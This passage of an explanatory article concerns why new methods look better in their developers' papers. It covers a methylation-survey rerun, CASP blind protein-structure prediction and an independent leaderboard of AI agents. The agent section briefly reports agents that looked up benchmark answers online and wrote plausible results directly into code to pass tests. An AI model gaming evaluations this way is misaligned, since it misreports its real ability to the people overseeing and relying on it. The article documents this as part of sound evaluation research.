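| MBCdeg | Gene activity | Good in most settings, with some complete failures | Worst in 10 of 15 settings |

Nießl and colleagues then swapped one part of the design at a time, and changing the datasets had the largest effect in both tasks. On the survival measures, PINSPlus always came first on its developers' datasets, regardless of which methods it was compared with, but was among the worst on NEMO's datasets.

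This is surprising because the two sets of data were so similar. Both came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection, and for eight of the ten cancers in NEMO's paper they had nearly the same number of patients. PINSPlus's developers had tested it on their own versions of all ten and found significant survival differences in nine. The main difference between the versions was how the teams had prepared the data. For example, NEMO's developers kept only the 5,000 methylation measurements that varied most, while the breast cancer data from PINSPlus's developers had more than 360,000.

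The rerun also showed that a default setting in a software package had sometimes turned an AUC in SFMEB's paper into one minus its true value. This error had made some competing methods look better than they were, so SFMEB was further ahead in the corrected results than its developers had claimed.

### Why three methods did worse

One of the four possible reasons Nießl and colleagues discuss is that developers choose a study design that suits their method. Developers have a motive to do so. Sauer quotes a preprint in which MBCdeg's developers explained their positive claims by saying that journals mostly accept a new method only if it has "some merits", a statement missing from the final version. But Nießl and colleagues saw no sign that any of the four teams had rigged its design, and the choice of competitors made little difference to how the gene-activity methods ranked. NEMO, the only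 method that held up, was also the only one whose developers had reused the design of an earlier benchmark study, which fits this explanation but is only a single case.

Another possibility is that the developers had fitted the methods to their own test data. This is most plausible for PINSPlus, because its lead depended on how the data were prepared. It is less plausible for MBCdeg, which is built mainly on an algorithm that other people had developed for a different task.

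The new users may also have been less skilled. Nießl and colleagues had to choose settings for data that the developers had never run their methods on. To avoid favouring any method, they fixed the settings before seeing results and mostly kept the published values. They acknowledge that PINSPlus's developers might have normalised NEMO's data first. They also tried another value of MBCdeg's main setting, but it didn't help.

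Finally, the rival's design may have tested something the method wasn't meant for. SFMEB's main claimed advantage is that it works without normalisation, and its developers had included mixed datasets on which normalisation tends to go wrong. The rival's design had no such data. MBCdeg's worst failures came in four settings where at least 60% of the genes differed between the groups. Its developers had already reported that it sometimes fails in such cases, so a reader of the original paper could have predicted part of its drop.

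A mismatch of purpose explains much of MBCdeg's result but little of PINSPlus's, since both papers dealt with the same cancers. For PINSPlus, tailoring and unskilled use are both still plausible, and the experiment can't separate them. It also can't establish how often any of these things happens, because it covered only four methods and moved each to only one other design. Sauer thinks a proper test of bias would need many repetitions by neutral researchers who know each method as well as its developers do. Such researchers are hard to find because the people who know a method best tend to like it.

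All four explanations imply that a new user with other data should expect worse performance than the original paper reported, so someone who only wants to choose a method doesn't need to know which is right. But the results undermine the claim that the developers' bias explains the whole 30-point gap in the methylation survey.

### Blind prediction of protein structures

A blind challenge removes some of this uncertainty, because developers run their own methods on cases that nobody outside a few laboratories has seen. The best-known example is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, held every two years since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and participants try to predict the shape from the sequence. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes the procedure:

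1. Laboratories that determine a structure by experiment tell the organisers about it before it appears in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive.
2. The organisers release the sequence but not the structure.
3. Participating groups submit their predictions.
4. Independent assessors score the predictions blindly, using standard measures, and rank the groups.

Participants in CASP can't adjust a method to structures they haven't seen, drop the proteins on which it does badly, or run a competitor at poor settings. The 2024 round, CASP16, had 101 targets from 56 experimental groups. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that 110 research groups submitted more than 128,000 predictions.

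At CASP in 2020, AlphaFold2, a deep learning system from DeepMind, largely solved structure prediction for single proteins. The best predictions for each target had a median score above 90, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with experiment. Tuning on a public test set could not explain these scores. Scores have barely risen since, probably because the remaining disagreement is mostly experimental error. In 2024 an assessor used the predictions to suggest corrections to three of the experimental structures.

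The record also contains failures that rarely appear in papers on new methods. In the 2024 round, deep learning did no better than traditional techniques on the 42 RNA targets, and almost all the RNA predictions were poor unless a similar structure was already known. Attempts to predict how strongly small molecules bind to proteins were, in the organisers' words, "very unsuccessful". The predicted and measured binding strengths had a rank correlation of only 0.42, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

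Hidden targets may not be representative, however. CASP depends on whatever structures laboratories are working on. In 2024 the targets for small molecules bound to proteins came from two drug companies and involved well-known proteins, and the public archive often already contained similar compounds. AlphaFold3, which the organisers ran as a control, beat every participating group on these targets, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite another study in which methods of this type did far worse on unfamiliar combinations of protein and small molecule. Targets also vary in difficulty between rounds. Predictions for complexes of several proteins seemed to improve between 2022 and 2024, but the assessors suspect that easier targets account for some of the gain.

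A blind test also cannot control what winners say about it. After the latest round, CASP17, Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin had come first in several categories. Their news came from the supercomputing centre, and they list only first places, one of them among automatic servers alone. The results are impressive, but CASP has many categories, and readers need the assessors' full rankings to see how the team did in the rest.

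### An independent test of AI agents

Companies that sell AI agents usually publish their own scores. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control program around it, and a better scaffold can raise the model's score. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks of programming, web browsing, scientific work and customer service, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. Previously, four or more of these models had been tested with the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks, so the published scores were a poor basis for comparing models.

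The choice of scaffold affected models differently. On one web-browsing benchmark, Anthropic's Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so an evaluator who used only one of them would have unintentionally favoured one company. Scaffolds built for a single benchmark also beat the team's general-purpose scaffold in 9 of 12 comparisons on one benchmark and 11 of 12 on another. Some of that advantage may come from tailoring to the benchmark, but a specialised scaffold can also be better at the task itself. Although one would expect longer reasoning to help, it did not raise accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

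Kapoor and colleagues also used a language model to search the records of the agents' actions, and checked a sample by hand. In eight cases on the AssistantBench benchmark, an agent had found the answer online, in the published dataset or in a paper. On two scientific benchmarks, some agents had written plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

The most serious problem Kapoor and colleagues found was in the official code of TAU-bench, a customer service benchmark. The code included a ready-made agent whose worked examples contained actual test tasks. They noticed only after they had paid for the runs, and they threw out the results. They had no stake in the agent, but their independence didn't protect them from an error in code they had reused. They found the error by reading the records of the runs, which a leaderboard that collects only final scores would not have.

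The team is more neutral about the models than about the scaffolds, because one contributor, Zachary Siegel, had helped to create one of the benchmarks and its specialised scaffold. Newer models have since replaced all nine in the study, so its rankings are out of date, but its findings about scaffolds and leaked answers don't depend on which model is best.

### When evaluators use a method badly

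A developer whose method loses an independent comparison can reply, sometimes correctly, that the evaluators didn't know how to use it. In the agent study, roughly 40% of the failed tasks on three benchmarks involved an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file, so some failures were probably due more to the test setup than to the model.

CASP provides better evidence that skill matters. Most groups that predicted protein complexes in 2024 built on AlphaFold3 or an earlier AlphaFold version for complexes. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, the top groups significantly outperformed default runs of the same programs. These groups prepared the input more carefully, sometimes modelled only part of a protein, and generated many candidates to choose from. An evaluator who ran the programs only with default settings would have underestimated what they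 can do.

Unequal skill can also bias a neutral comparison against new methods, because evaluators often have years of experience with an established method but only the documentation for a recent one. This could explain part of the gap in the methylation survey.

The strength of the objection depends on what the developer claims. If the developer claims that the method works well for anyone who follows the instructions, a competent outsider's result is the right test, and a poor result counts against the method or its documentation. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* suggests that performance in non-expert hands may even be more important to measure, since developers can't help every user. If the developer claims only that a skilled user can achieve good results, the outsider's score may be too low.

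One way to settle such a dispute is to let the developer run the method on the evaluators' data without seeing the answers. Suppose the original paper reported 90% accuracy and the evaluators got 82%. If the developer gets 89% on the evaluators' data, the evaluators probably used the method badly. If the developer gets 83%, the method does worse on these data even when its developer runs it. The developers of the baselines must have the same opportunity. Nobody should see a score until the settings are final, because otherwise the test data could be used to choose the settings, as validation data are.

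Nießl and colleagues mention one comparison co-written by the developers of every method, and another in which the researchers asked the developers to check that the methods were set up correctly. Sauer describes a further safeguard for simulated data, in which one team generates the data and a second team chooses the settings for all the methods without knowing how the data were generated.

### Money, access and reuse

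Independent evaluators often depend on the people they evaluate. OpenAI gave Kapoor and colleagues free use of its models, although most of their funding came from foundations and Princeton University. The researchers disclosed the free access and published the agents' records, so others can check the results. The dependence can be greater, as when Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who had paid for FrontierMath.

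Even without such ties, evaluators can test only what they can afford and obtain. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one web-browsing benchmark because they expected the runs to cost about $20,000, half the cost of the rest of the project. They also found that some companies replace a model with another version under the same name without notice. As a result, outside evaluators may not know which model produced a score, and later teams may not be able to repeat the test.

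Developers can also learn from a published benchmark how evaluators are likely to test their next method. For example, NEMO's developers first published a comparison of existing methods, intended as neutral, and then added NEMO's results to it. They could no longer pick datasets that favored NEMO, but while developing it they knew the datasets and how every competitor had done on them. That comparison alone couldn't show whether NEMO's performance depended on this knowledge, but its good results in PINSPlus's study design suggest that it didn't.

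CASP avoids the problem by using new targets in every round. Old targets go into the public archive, where anyone can train on them. Language models recently attempted the tasks of early CASP rounds and beat the best automatic methods of that time, which some people took as a sign of general ability. Ouyang argues in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that the models were remembering known structures.

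Few fields have laboratories that produce a hundred new test cases every two years. Where new data are scarce, Boulesteix and colleagues recommend many neutral comparisons by different teams, followed by a meta-analysis, as in medicine. A single comparison is rarely enough, since the studies in their survey used a median of five datasets, and a different method might well have come first on another team's five.
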